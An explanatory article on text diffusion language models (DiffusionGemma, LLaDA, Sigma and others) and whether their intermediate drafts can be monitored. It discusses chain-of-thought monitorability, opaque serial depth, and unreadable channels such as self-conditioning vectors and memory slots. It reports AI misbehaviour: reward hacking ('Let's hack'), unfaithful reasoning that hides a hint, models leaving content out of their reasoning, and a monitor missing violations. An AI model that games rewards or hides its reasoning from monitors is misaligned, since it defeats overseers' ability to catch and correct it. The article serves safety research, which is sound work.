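# Monitoring the intermediate drafts of text diffusion models

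## How text diffusion models write and why their drafts might be monitored

A text diffusion model is a language model that starts with a block of blanks or random words and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text is finished. Most language models in use today instead add one small piece of text at a time and never go back to change it. Companies build diffusion models mainly for speed, but the method also produces a series of intermediate drafts, which whoever runs the model can save.

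People oversee ordinary language models partly by reading the reasoning those models write before they answer. The drafts of a diffusion model might serve the same purpose. The most direct evidence on this comes from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of a diffusion model that Google released in June 2026.

Both kinds of model treat text as a string of tokens: words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 of them. Both also run on a transformer, the layered neural network behind nearly all current language models. They part ways over the order of work. An autoregressive model goes left to right. At each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and moves on. The probability of a whole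 text is the product of those choices:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A chain of thought is the intermediate work that a language model writes as text before or alongside its answer, such as the steps of a calculation or a plan for a piece of code. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers.

### The case for reading a chain of thought

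The standard argument for monitoring this text comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations. The paper gives two reasons to expect the text to be informative, one stronger than the other.

One reason is necessity. While a transformer produces a single token, information moves up through its layers and never back down. To use a late layer's result in another round of calculation, the model has to write something down as a token and read it back in. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. A monitor (a person, model or classifier that inspects the text for signs of a problem) can then see something the calculation needed.

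A monitor that can see the drafts may still not understand them. Korbak and colleagues argue that models learn language from human writing and by default keep using words roughly as humans do. But nothing in the architecture prevents a model from developing a code that humans can't read.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often reason out loud even when they don't need to. They can be blunt about it, and some have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in their reward. Such reasoning has helped researchers catch misbehaviour that the models' actions alone would not have revealed, but training can remove this habit.

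Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a chain of thought can contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest stays in the hidden activations, the numbers inside the network. They also noted that some dangerous acts may need hardly any reasoning. Experiments support the first concern. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether the models mentioned a hint when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Those figures probably overstate the problem. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned, and that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

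Exame also describes a stranger result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored records of another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security setting. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the log of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not explain why or give the number of records. One guess is that plausible reasoning in the chain of thought led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged.

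At the end of 2026, such monitoring works less well than it did. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's December 2 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening. In the technical paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

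Recent results bear on both of Korbak's reasons. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; for the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. So fewer tasks now need visible text. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers instruct them to, which weakens the argument from habit, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

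Korbak and colleagues warned of another threat, that new architectures might let models do long serial reasoning in continuous hidden states and so never put their thoughts into words. The 25 experts AISI interviewed for a report, which it summarises in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant. Text diffusion models are hard to place in this debate because they do a great deal of computation before settling on a block of text, but what they work on at every step is at least partly text.

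### From masks to words

Early text diffusion models used masks, and many newer ones do too. To train one, developers pick a noise level t between 0 and 1 and give each token an independent probability t of being replaced by a mask, a special blank symbol. At t = 0 the text is intact, and at t = 1 only masks remain. The network is trained to predict the original token behind every mask from the masked text. Since t varies from example to example, the same network learns both to fill in one missing word and to write from nothing.

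The model writes by reversing the damage. It repeatedly predicts tokens and "locks in" some of them, as ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM* puts it. In each denoising step, the network passes once over the canvas, the block of positions under revision, and computes a probability for every token at every position. The sampler, a short program outside the network, then commits some of the predictions by leaving them on the canvas, and remasks the other positions. The next step starts from the result.

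Suppose the canvas stands at noise level t and the step should bring it down to a lower level s. A position that already holds a word keeps it. For a position that still holds a mask,

P(it stays a mask) = s / t

P(it becomes the word v) = (1 − s / t) · p(v | canvas at t)

where p is the network's prediction for that position. The ratio s / t comes from simple counting. At level t a share t of the tokens has turned into masks, at level s only a share s, and every token in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one.

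Suppose a user writes that someone buys three red pens and four blue ones at 2 dollars each, and asks for the total. The canvas has nine positions, and three steps take t from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, then to 0. In the first step s / t is 2/3, so on average three of the nine masks become words. In the second it is 1/2, so on average three of the remaining six become words. In the third it is 0, so all the remaining masks become words.

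| Step | Predicted draft | Committed in this step | Carried draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( 3 + 4 ) × 2 = 12 | ( and + and = | ( ▢ + ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ = ▢ |
| 2 | ( 3 + 4 ) × 2 = 14 | 3 and 4 and 2 | ( 3 + 4 ▢ ▢ 2 = ▢ |
| 3 | ( 3 + 4 ) × 2 = 14 | ) and × and 14 | ( 3 + 4 ) × 2 = 14 |

The formula picks positions at random, but practical samplers usually commit the network's highest-confidence predictions first, so the brackets and signs tend to appear before the answer.

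Each step produces two drafts. The predicted draft is the model's best guess at every position, including guesses that the sampler is about to discard. The carried draft is what remains on the canvas for the next step. The wrong total, 12, appears only in the first predicted draft, so someone who saved only the carried drafts or read only the answer would miss it.

Tokens committed in the same step can clash, because the model predicts each one from the canvas as it stood at the start of the step, without taking the other new tokens into account. If the example stopped after one step, the model would have written that (3 + 4) × 2 = 12. Using more steps reduces clashes but makes generation slower. It also gives an overseer more drafts, with less change between them.

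### Random tokens instead of masks

Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* says that in masked diffusion, once a word has replaced a mask, later steps cannot correct it, even if the words around it turn out differently from what the model predicted. Some newer masked models relax this restriction. LLaDA2.1, for example, adds a way to edit tokens already in place.

DiffusionGemma gets rid of the mask altogether. In uniform-state diffusion the training noise consists of random tokens from the vocabulary. In the notation of the DiffusionGemma Team's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a position in the damaged text holds token v with probability

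κ · [1 if v is the original token, otherwise 0] + (1 − κ) / V

where V is the size of the vocabulary and κ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise rises. A fresh canvas is thus 256 random tokens, and the network has to work out which of them are noise. At each step the sampler keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty and fills the other positions with new random tokens. (The model also passes itself a set of vectors built from its last predictions, so the canvas is not the only thing that travels between steps.) A token that survived one step can still lose its place in the next, right up to the moment the block is complete.

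The same report gives a general form that covers both methods. The next canvas is a random draw from

Step(current canvas, the network's prediction of the clean text)

and masked and uniform-state diffusion are two choices of the function Step. Neither has clearly won on quality. By perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the uniform-state models trail the masked ones, but *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites results in which better samplers put them ahead on the text they actually generate. The paper also warns that perplexities from different diffusion families are not comparable in the first place.

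A mask shows that a position is undecided, but a uniform-state canvas fills undecided positions with random tokens, so a reader cannot tell by looking whether an odd token is leftover noise or the model's choice. Anyone reading these drafts has to log which tokens the sampler accepted, or use the predicted drafts instead.

DiffusionGemma writes longer texts in blocks. It denoises a canvas of 256 positions, adds the result to the context and starts on a new random canvas. All positions within a block can influence one another, but the model writes the blocks strictly from left to right and can't revise a finished one. DiffusionGemma also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning over many blocks before answering. On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, it produced about 6,400 tokens per problem, or about 25 blocks, in about 390 passes through the network.

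There are two layers of text to monitor, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the finished blocks of reasoning, which form an ordinary chain of thought that a monitor can read just as it would read Gemma's. The second is the well over three hundred drafts that the model writes while producing those blocks, which users normally don't see.

### The models and how good they are

LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, is a masked diffusion model that its developers trained from scratch. Dream, with 7 billion, was cheaper to train because its developers started with Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and retrained it for diffusion. In 2026 researchers at Renmin University and ByteDance released iLLaDA, an improved LLaDA trained on 12 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* lists average benchmark scores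 for the base versions: 51.1 for LLaDA, 61.4 for Dream, 63.9 for iLLaDA and 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B. iLLaDA therefore roughly matches Qwen2.5 as a base model, but it scores 67.1 to Qwen2.5's 77.1 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that iLLaDA has had no reinforcement learning, which may partly explain the gap, and that the comparison is not fully matched.

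Larger models do better. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) reports an average score of 73.5 for its flash version in the slower, quality-first mode, against 71.5 for the autoregressive Ling-flash-2.0 and 73.1 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. In this mode, the flash version produces 3.6 tokens per pass, compared with one for an autoregressive model. A faster mode produces 5.9 tokens per pass and averages 72.3.

DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.8 billion at a time, and it started life as the autoregressive Gemma 4 26B A4B. That gives it a true sibling, which is rare and useful. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares the two, along with several rivals, all with thinking switched on where the model offers it:

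| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, run left to right | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

The speeds are hard to compare directly because the first three rows come from a single H100 chip, LLaDA ran on eight newer chips, and the team timed Mercury through its public interface. Gemma reached 303 with the help of a technique for predicting several tokens ahead. The diffusion models' speed advantage also depends on load, and at around 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive models start to produce more text in total. Google's launch post, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), recommends standard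 Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

DiffusionGemma scores 19 points lower than Gemma 4 on AIME, but running the same weights from left to right recovers 15 of those points (second row). Most of the gap therefore comes from writing in parallel, and only a little from abilities lost in retraining.

Mercury 2 is a commercial model from the company Inception, which has since replaced it twice. Mercury 2.5 runs at 1,107 tokens per second, and Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* describes its quality as comparable to small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and runs at 1,068 tokens per second, according to iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*. It beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on tests of agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own) at four to eight times their speed, according to company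 figures in TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce*. So diffusion models now compete for the work where oversight matters most. But Inception keeps Mercury's weights closed, and outsiders' knowledge of drafts comes from the smaller open models.

### What a draft might fail to show

Korbak's argument from necessity applies only partly to these models. Within a block, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer through the next denoising step. A calculation too long for one pass must therefore rely on the information carried between steps, which includes the canvas. But the rest of that information need not be words, and the finished block may contain no trace of the calculation.

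Engels and colleagues describe how this could happen in DiffusionGemma. The model could keep several options for a token open at once, or revise a token halfway through. A later position in the block could also determine an earlier one, so that the text reads as if a conclusion followed from its premises when the model had fixed the conclusion first. They therefore distinguish variable transparency, which means that we can understand the snapshots of the model's state, from algorithmic transparency, which means that we can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. Perfectly legible drafts would give us variable transparency but might not give us algorithmic transparency.

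The stray 12 in the worked example may mean that the model multiplied 3 by 4 and then dropped that plan, in which case the draft preserves a piece of reasoning that the answer lacks. Or 12 may just have been a likely number to find after an equals sign in a sum about pens, and an overseer who took it for abandoned reasoning would have learned something false. If the drafts only ever showed the final sentence taking shape, they would mislead nobody, but there would be no reason to read them. Draft monitoring is useful only if an overseer can learn something true from the drafts about how the output came about, and can't learn it from the final text.

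## What passes from one denoising step to the next

A draft can help explain an answer only if something in it could have affected the answer. In the sum about the pens, the wrong total 12 appeared in the first predicted draft and then disappeared. Whether the 12 could have affected the final answer depends on what the network receives at the start of the second step, which differs between text diffusion models.

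"Intermediate state" can mean four things. Two are text: the carried draft, which is left on the canvas, and the predicted draft, which consists of the model's best guesses. The third is the vectors, long lists of numbers, that some models pass to the next step alongside the canvas. The fourth is the hidden activations, which the network computes layer by layer in every step and normally has to recompute in the next.

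| State | Can an overseer read it? | Does a plain masked model pass it on? | Does DiffusionGemma pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted draft | Yes, from a log | Only the tokens the sampler commits | Yes, as part of a blend |
| Carried vectors | Not without translation | It has none | Yes |
| Hidden activations | Not without translation | No | No |

### Plain masked models carry only tokens

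A plain masked model has nothing between a word and a mask: "no intermediate state exists", as *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) puts it. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaState*, write the whole run as a chain,

p(run) = p(x_T) · p(x_{T−1} | x_T) · … · p(x₀ | x₁)

where x_T is the canvas full of masks and x₀ the finished text. Each canvas depends on the one before it and on nothing else. The network computes a long vector for every position, the sampler reduces each vector to a word or a mask, and the rest is lost. Xia and colleagues call this the "Information Island" issue.

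In the pens example, the second step would have started from the same canvas if the discarded guess had been 13 or 900 instead of 12, so the guess can't have affected anything that came later. An overseer with a log of predicted drafts can still read the guess, even though it is no longer available to the model.

A discarded guess can still be evidence, because it came from the same activations as the committed tokens and may share a cause with them. If the network had started to treat the problem as a multiplication, that could have produced both a discarded 12 and a multiplication sign that the sampler kept. The positions the sampler kept also hint at where the model was most confident.

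The same network reads a nearly identical canvas at the next step, so it will often make the same guess again. In a plain masked model, ten predicted drafts in a row with a 12 at the end come from ten separate computations with similar inputs, though they are easy to misread as a plan that the model is holding on to.

Discarded guesses also contain much information about the final text. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA on school mathematics problems and found that the final token at a position was often already among the five most likely candidates there, even in early steps. They consider discarding these predictions a waste of computation, and several groups have now built models that keep them.

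Caching is the one exception to the rule that only tokens pass between steps. Some software speeds up masked models by reusing hidden activations from earlier steps, on the grounds that they change little. Xia and colleagues mention two examples, dLLM-Cache and Fast-dLLM. The reused activations only replace values that the network would otherwise recompute.

### One step of DiffusionGemma

Google's documentation and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* both describe DiffusionGemma as a uniform-state model, although some accounts call it a masked model. It passes both tokens and vectors from one denoising step to the next.

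Before denoising starts, the network reads the prompt once and stores some of the resulting activations for later passes to use. This store stays the same while a block is denoised (Grootendorst, 2026, *A Visual Guide to DiffusionGemma*), so one step can't use it to pass information to the next. The sampler then fills the canvas with random tokens and sets the self-conditioning matrix S to zero. S has one row for each canvas position.

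**Forward pass.** The model looks up the embedding of each token on the canvas, the vector that represents the token inside the network. A small additional network processes S, and the model adds the result to the embeddings. In the first step S is all zeros and contributes nothing. The transformer layers then process the sum, and the model outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

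**Temperature.** The sampler divides the logits by a temperature τ and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. The temperature falls in a straight line from 0.8 towards 0.4. At step n of a possible 48,

τ = 0.8 − 0.4 · (n − 1) / 48

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier candidates. Two candidates with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 move to 62% and 38% at 0.8, and to 73% and 27% at 0.4. Google says a block typically takes 12 to 16 steps, so most blocks finish with the temperature still around 0.7. Only blocks that are slow to settle get near the bottom of the range.

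**The vectors.** Engels and colleagues give the matrix for the next step as

S = softmax(logits) · W_E

where the logits are those already divided by the temperature, and W_E is the embedding table, with one row per token in the vocabulary. Each row of S is therefore an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives 70% to 14 and 30% to 12 at the last position of the pens example, that row is

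0.7 · embedding(14) + 0.3 · embedding(12)

Here the rejected 12 does reach the next step, so it could affect what the model writes elsewhere on the canvas even if it never appears in a carried draft.

**The canvas.** The sampler draws a candidate token for each position at random from that position's probabilities. It then decides which candidates to keep by their entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

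H = −Σ p · log p

With natural logarithms, a position's entropy is about 0.01 when one token has 99.9% of the probability and one other token has the rest. It is about 0.06 for a 99% to 1% split and 0.69 for an even split between two tokens.

The sampler sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy and keeps the longest run for which

(sum of the entropies) − (largest entropy in the run) ≤ 0.1

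Suppose a canvas had five positions, with entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.9.

| Run of positions | Sum | Sum minus largest | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one | 0.01 | 0 | Yes |
| First two | 0.03 | 0.01 | Yes |
| First three | 0.08 | 0.03 | Yes |
| First four | 0.14 | 0.08 | Yes |
| All five | 1.04 | 0.14 | No |

The sampler keeps the first four candidates and puts a new random token in the fifth position. The rule limits clashes between tokens committed in the same step. A token the model is certain of can't clash with the others, and a single uncertain token has no other uncertain token to clash with, so the rule leaves the largest entropy out of the sum.

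The sampler can keep tokens that the model is unsure about, which matters to anyone reading the drafts. Because the rule leaves out the largest entropy, it never tests how uncertain the last admitted token is. Without the 0.06 in the example, the sampler would admit the position at 0.9, since the other three entropies add up to only 0.08. The sampler also always keeps at least one token, even when the model is unsure about all of them. A kept token may not even be the model's best guess, because the sampler drew it at random.

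The sampler stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and two predicted drafts in a row are identical, or when it reaches 48 steps. *DiffusionGemma: The First Diffusion LLM (dLLM) Natively Supported in vLLM* (vLLM Team and Google DeepMind Team, 2026) describes how the model then moves to the next block. The finished block is the last predicted draft, not the noisier canvas that the model had been carrying. The network reads this text once, with the self-conditioning vectors set to zero, and stores activations for it as it did for the prompt. The next block starts with an empty S.

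The vectors therefore never carry over from one block to the next. Later blocks can use what the model worked out in S during those 12 or 16 steps only if it got into the finished 256 tokens. Even in a long chain of thought, the uncertainty about what the model carries is limited to the steps within each block.

### What the canvas leaves out

The sampler can replace tokens it has already accepted, which Google's developer guide describes as self-correction. In *DiffusionGemma Explained*, Gao rebuilt the model from its published weights and looked for such replacements in two runs, one on an open question and one on a magic-square puzzle. The sampler almost never replaced an accepted token. Two prompts are a small sample, but if the pattern holds, the draft carried between steps behaves much like a masked model's, with random tokens in place of the masks.

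Gao also explains that the network can distinguish those random tokens from real ones because it receives both the token on the canvas and the blend of its last predictions for that position. If the canvas has "zebra" where the blend is nearly all "the", "zebra" is noise. An overseer who has logged the probabilities can make the same comparison.

Gao's code carries only the table of probabilities from step to step and draws the canvas from it when the next step begins. This is possible because the canvas depends only on those probabilities and the sampler's random numbers. Gao suggests that one could see the self-conditioning signal as the model's main input rather than an extra. The canvas does add a decision, because where the signal blends 14 and 12, a 14 on the canvas gives all the other positions a definite number to stay consistent with.

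The two channels also differ enormously in size. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, which is 2¹⁸, so one token can carry at most 18 bits and a full canvas at most

256 × 18 = 4,608 bits

The *Technical Report* lists the embedding table at 740 million parameters, or about 2,800 numbers per token. S has 256 rows of that length, or roughly 720,000 numbers. If each number takes up 16 bits, S takes up about 11.5 million bits, about 2,500 times the capacity of the canvas.

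Both figures are upper limits. Random filler on the canvas carries no information from the model, so if the sampler has kept five tokens, they carry at most 90 bits in total, plus whatever their positions reveal. The vectors are more constrained than their length suggests, because each must be a weighted average of token embeddings. Once the model gives a token 99.9% probability, the vector is practically that token's embedding and carries little more information than the token itself.

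The channels therefore differ most at the start of a block. After the first step, the canvas may have one or two real tokens among 250 random ones, while S already contains a guess for every position. At that stage, the predicted drafts are much more informative than the carried ones, and DiffusionGemma, unlike a plain masked model, passes the information in the predicted drafts to the next step.

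The next step also receives information that the predicted drafts leave out. A predicted draft shows only the top token at each position, but the runners-up also go into S. Engels and colleagues put the longest stretch of unreadable computation at 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if overseers can't read the full blend, and at 1.1 times if they can. Their first tests are encouraging, but they note that the formula for S pulls the vectors towards the embeddings of real tokens, and warn that other models may lack this feature.

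### Masked models that keep their guesses

Several groups have added a second channel to masked models, and the details determine how much of it an overseer could read. The simplest to read is soft-masking, which Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Committed tokens stay as they are. At a position that is still undecided, the network receives

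(1 − λ) · mask + λ · (π₁ · token₁ + … + π_k · token_k)

The k tokens are the most likely ones from the previous step, and the weights π are their probabilities, scaled to sum to 1. The share λ grows with the model's confidence. If the model gives "12" a probability of 60% and "14" a probability of 20%, with k = 2 and λ = 0.4, the next step receives a mixture of 60% mask, 30% "12" and 10% "14".

A draft in this kind of model is a text in which every gap has a short list of weighted candidates. Nothing else passes between steps, so an overseer can record all of it in words and numbers. The method adds only three parameters, but the model needs further training to use the mixtures of candidates. Hersche and colleagues applied it to Dream-7B and its coding version, and both scored higher on programming tests, especially with few denoising steps.

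Hu and colleagues' Residual Context Diffusion looks similar on paper. It too mixes the mask with predicted tokens, but it averages over the whole vocabulary instead of a short list, as DiffusionGemma does. And it sets the share of the blend by the opposite principle:

α = H / log V

Here H is the entropy of the prediction and V is the vocabulary size, so the blend gets more weight where the model is less certain. Hu and colleagues reason that uncertain positions contain more information that later steps can use.

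This choice is awkward for an overseer because the blend has the most influence where it averages hundreds of words, which is where a list of the top few candidates reveals least about it. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, the maximum entropy is 17 bits. An even split between 12 and 14 has an entropy of one bit, so the blend makes up only 6% of what the next step receives. An even spread over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits, which raises the blend's share to 59%. A temperature setting can raise or lower these shares. In soft-masking, by contrast, the blend has the most influence where one or two words dominate.

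Residual Context Diffusion also shows why developers might want such a channel. Hu and colleagues report gains of 4 to 11 percentage points across a range of benchmarks. On AIME competition problems, the method nearly doubled accuracy and could match the original model's best accuracy in as little as a fifth of the steps. Converting an existing model took only about 300 million tokens of training.

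MetaState, built by Xia and colleagues, passes on the information least like text. It adds a fixed number of memory slots to a masked model. After each step, one small module reads the network's last-layer activations into the slots, a second controls how much of the old content is overwritten, and a third feeds the slots back into the embeddings at the next step. The original model doesn't change, and the new modules add about 0.6% to its parameters. Tests with LLaDA and Dream on mathematics and code showed an average gain of 4.5 points over the unmodified models, but some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the memory.

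MetaState's drafts look just like those of a plain masked model, with words and masks on the canvas and a best guess at every position. But MetaState also carries memory slots from one step to the next, and an overseer couldn't tell from saved drafts alone that the slots exist. The vectors carried in soft-masking and Residual Context Diffusion are at least averages of token embeddings. A memory slot comes from hidden activations, and no formula relates it to the vocabulary, so an overseer would have to run experiments to find out what it holds.

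### Continuous diffusion

Unlike the models described so far, which all keep some words on the canvas, continuous diffusion models keep none until the end. Image generators learn to remove random numbers that have been added to pixel values, but, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains, there is no well-defined way to add such noise to a word. Some models solve this problem by using masks, while continuous models turn every token into a vector and add the noise to the vector.

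According to Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, continuous models arrived in 2022 with Diffusion-LM, research on them nearly stopped after 2023, and the approach came back in 2026. Dieleman, a DeepMind researcher who worked on two of the early models, calls the reasons for the decline speculative. One possible reason is a May 2023 measurement showing that Plaid, a continuous model, was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one.

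Researchers still disagree about the limits of continuous models. In August the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* argued that problems with the geometry of the vector space ultimately limit these models. In October two teams published continuous models with 8 billion parameters, the same size as LLaDA.

One is NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, or Sigma for short, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, report as ahead of comparable masked and autoregressive models on mathematics and coding. Sigma represents each token as a point on a sphere in 16 dimensions. It writes in blocks of 32 positions, and each position begins as 16 random numbers. At noise level t the state of a position is

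z_t = α_t · e + σ_t · noise

where e is the point for the true token, and α grows as σ shrinks over the run. In each step the network turns the current states into probabilities for all 131,072 tokens in its vocabulary. It averages the corresponding points, weighted by probability, to get a best estimate ê. One of Sigma's two standard samplers then computes the state at the next, lower noise level s as

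z_s = α_s · ê + σ_s · (the noise implied by z_t and ê)

Only after the last step does the sampler pick the likeliest token at each position.

Sigma therefore has no carried draft in text form. It has a predicted draft at every step, which matters more than in a plain masked model because the estimate ê goes directly into the next state. But the network compresses 131,072 probabilities into 16 numbers, so many different mixtures of words must end up at almost the same point. A log of the probabilities will therefore contain distinctions that are not passed to the next step.

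Sigma, the continuous model, passes on 16 numbers per position and also feeds back its previous estimate, which brings the total to 32. DiffusionGemma, the discrete model, passes on about 2,800. By this count, the continuous model passes on far less non-text information than the discrete one, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels.

The other October model, Lafa, keeps embeddings as long as those of the autoregressive models from which it started. Chavan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Flow Language Models*, describe a step as a move part of the way towards the current prediction:

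new state = old state + r · (blend of predicted tokens − old state)

r = (τ′ − τ) / (1 − τ)

In this formula τ is a time, not a temperature. It runs from 0 to 1 for each position, and τ′ is its value after the step. A position that goes from 0.5 to 0.75 covers half the remaining distance. The model learns in training how fast τ rises at each position, and τ is generally higher at the start of a block than at the end. So in a series of Lafa's predicted drafts, the first words may settle before the last ones simply because of this schedule.

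Replacing each carried vector with the nearest token may not recover the draft. The *Technical Report* warns that states can drift into empty parts of the space, where the nearest token is unrelated to the text. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) notes that several recent continuous models need a trained decoder for this reason. Sigma and Lafa avoid the problem because they already compute word probabilities at every step. *ELF* (2026) lists four other recent lines of work that train on word predictions along the whole path from noise to text. An overseer of any of these models should save the word probabilities rather than rely on the vectors alone.

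Developers are also cutting the number of steps. A faster version of Sigma produces 8 tokens per pass on mathematics, so a block of 32 takes about four passes. Lafa can write a whole block in a single step. When it does, the first predicted draft is also the final text, so only the hidden activations are left to inspect.

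## How much computation fits between readable states

An overseer who reads a model's drafts doesn't see the computation between one readable state and the next. In a plain masked model, that computation is a single denoising step. In DiffusionGemma, it is also one step if overseers can read the self-conditioning vectors, but all the steps of a block if they can't.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much computation a model can do between readable states. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can run without passing through something a person could read.

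### Depth as the longest path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. They treat the network as a circuit, in which numbers flow along wires through gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Counting the network's layers would be simpler, but researchers don't agree on what counts as a layer, and some layers do far more computation than others.

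The sum about the pens, (3 + 4) × 2, has depth 2 because the multiplication has to wait for the addition. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only 3, because you can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, a sum of n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up. Depth is the time a calculation would take with unlimited helpers, regardless of the total work.

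A very small network shows how the count goes. It has one input, two layers of four units and one output.

| Part | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply, apply a function | 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, apply a function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one that isn't enormous. Without the size limit, any function would count as shallow, because a circuit could store the answer to every possible input in a table. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real language model, but any circuit of allowed size that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the depth. All the depth figures below are upper bounds of this kind.

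The last ingredient is readability. Someone marks the nodes of the circuit that a person could interpret, including the model's input and output. For each marked node u, let f_u be the function that computes u from the marked nodes before it. Then

opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all marked nodes u

In an autoregressive model every written token is a marked node, so no unreadable path is longer than the computation of one token.

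### From depth to visible reasoning

With this definition, Korbak's argument from necessity has three parts:

1. Some tasks need a long series of dependent steps.
2. A model can run only a limited series of steps without writing text.
3. A model that carries out such a task must therefore put part of the work into text.

Theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that some problems with reasonably fast step-by-step solutions have no shallow circuit of reasonable size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a formal version of planning as an example. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the most worrying tasks are of this kind. For instance, a model would probably have to develop and repeatedly revise a plan to run an unauthorised AI system inside a company. Redwood concedes that models can do some harmful things without much serial reasoning.

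The limit on unwritten steps comes from the architecture. Suppose a transformer has L layers, vectors of D numbers and a context of N tokens. Each layer adds up products over the D numbers, which takes a depth of about log D. Attention, the operation that lets one position draw on others, also adds up over the N tokens, which takes about log N. The layers run one after another, so the depth for one token grows in proportion to

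L · (log N + log D)

Doubling the context adds only a level or two of depth per layer. Depth also grows slowly as models get larger. Redwood Research estimates from the trend in open models that it would double every three to four years. A model that fed its hidden state back into itself for 1,000 steps, however, would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

The bound is hard to apply because nobody knows which tasks fit into a depth of, say, 20,000. GPT-6 Astra can solve far longer mathematics problems without written working than earlier models could. Yet Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of its current models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". They think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, but they don't know whether depth is the reason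 it is harder to monitor. Unwritten reasoning can apparently improve a great deal with a modest increase in depth, or perhaps none. The bound rules out sufficiently long hidden calculations, but overseers can't tell from it which dangerous plans would require calculations that long.

### The figures for DiffusionGemma

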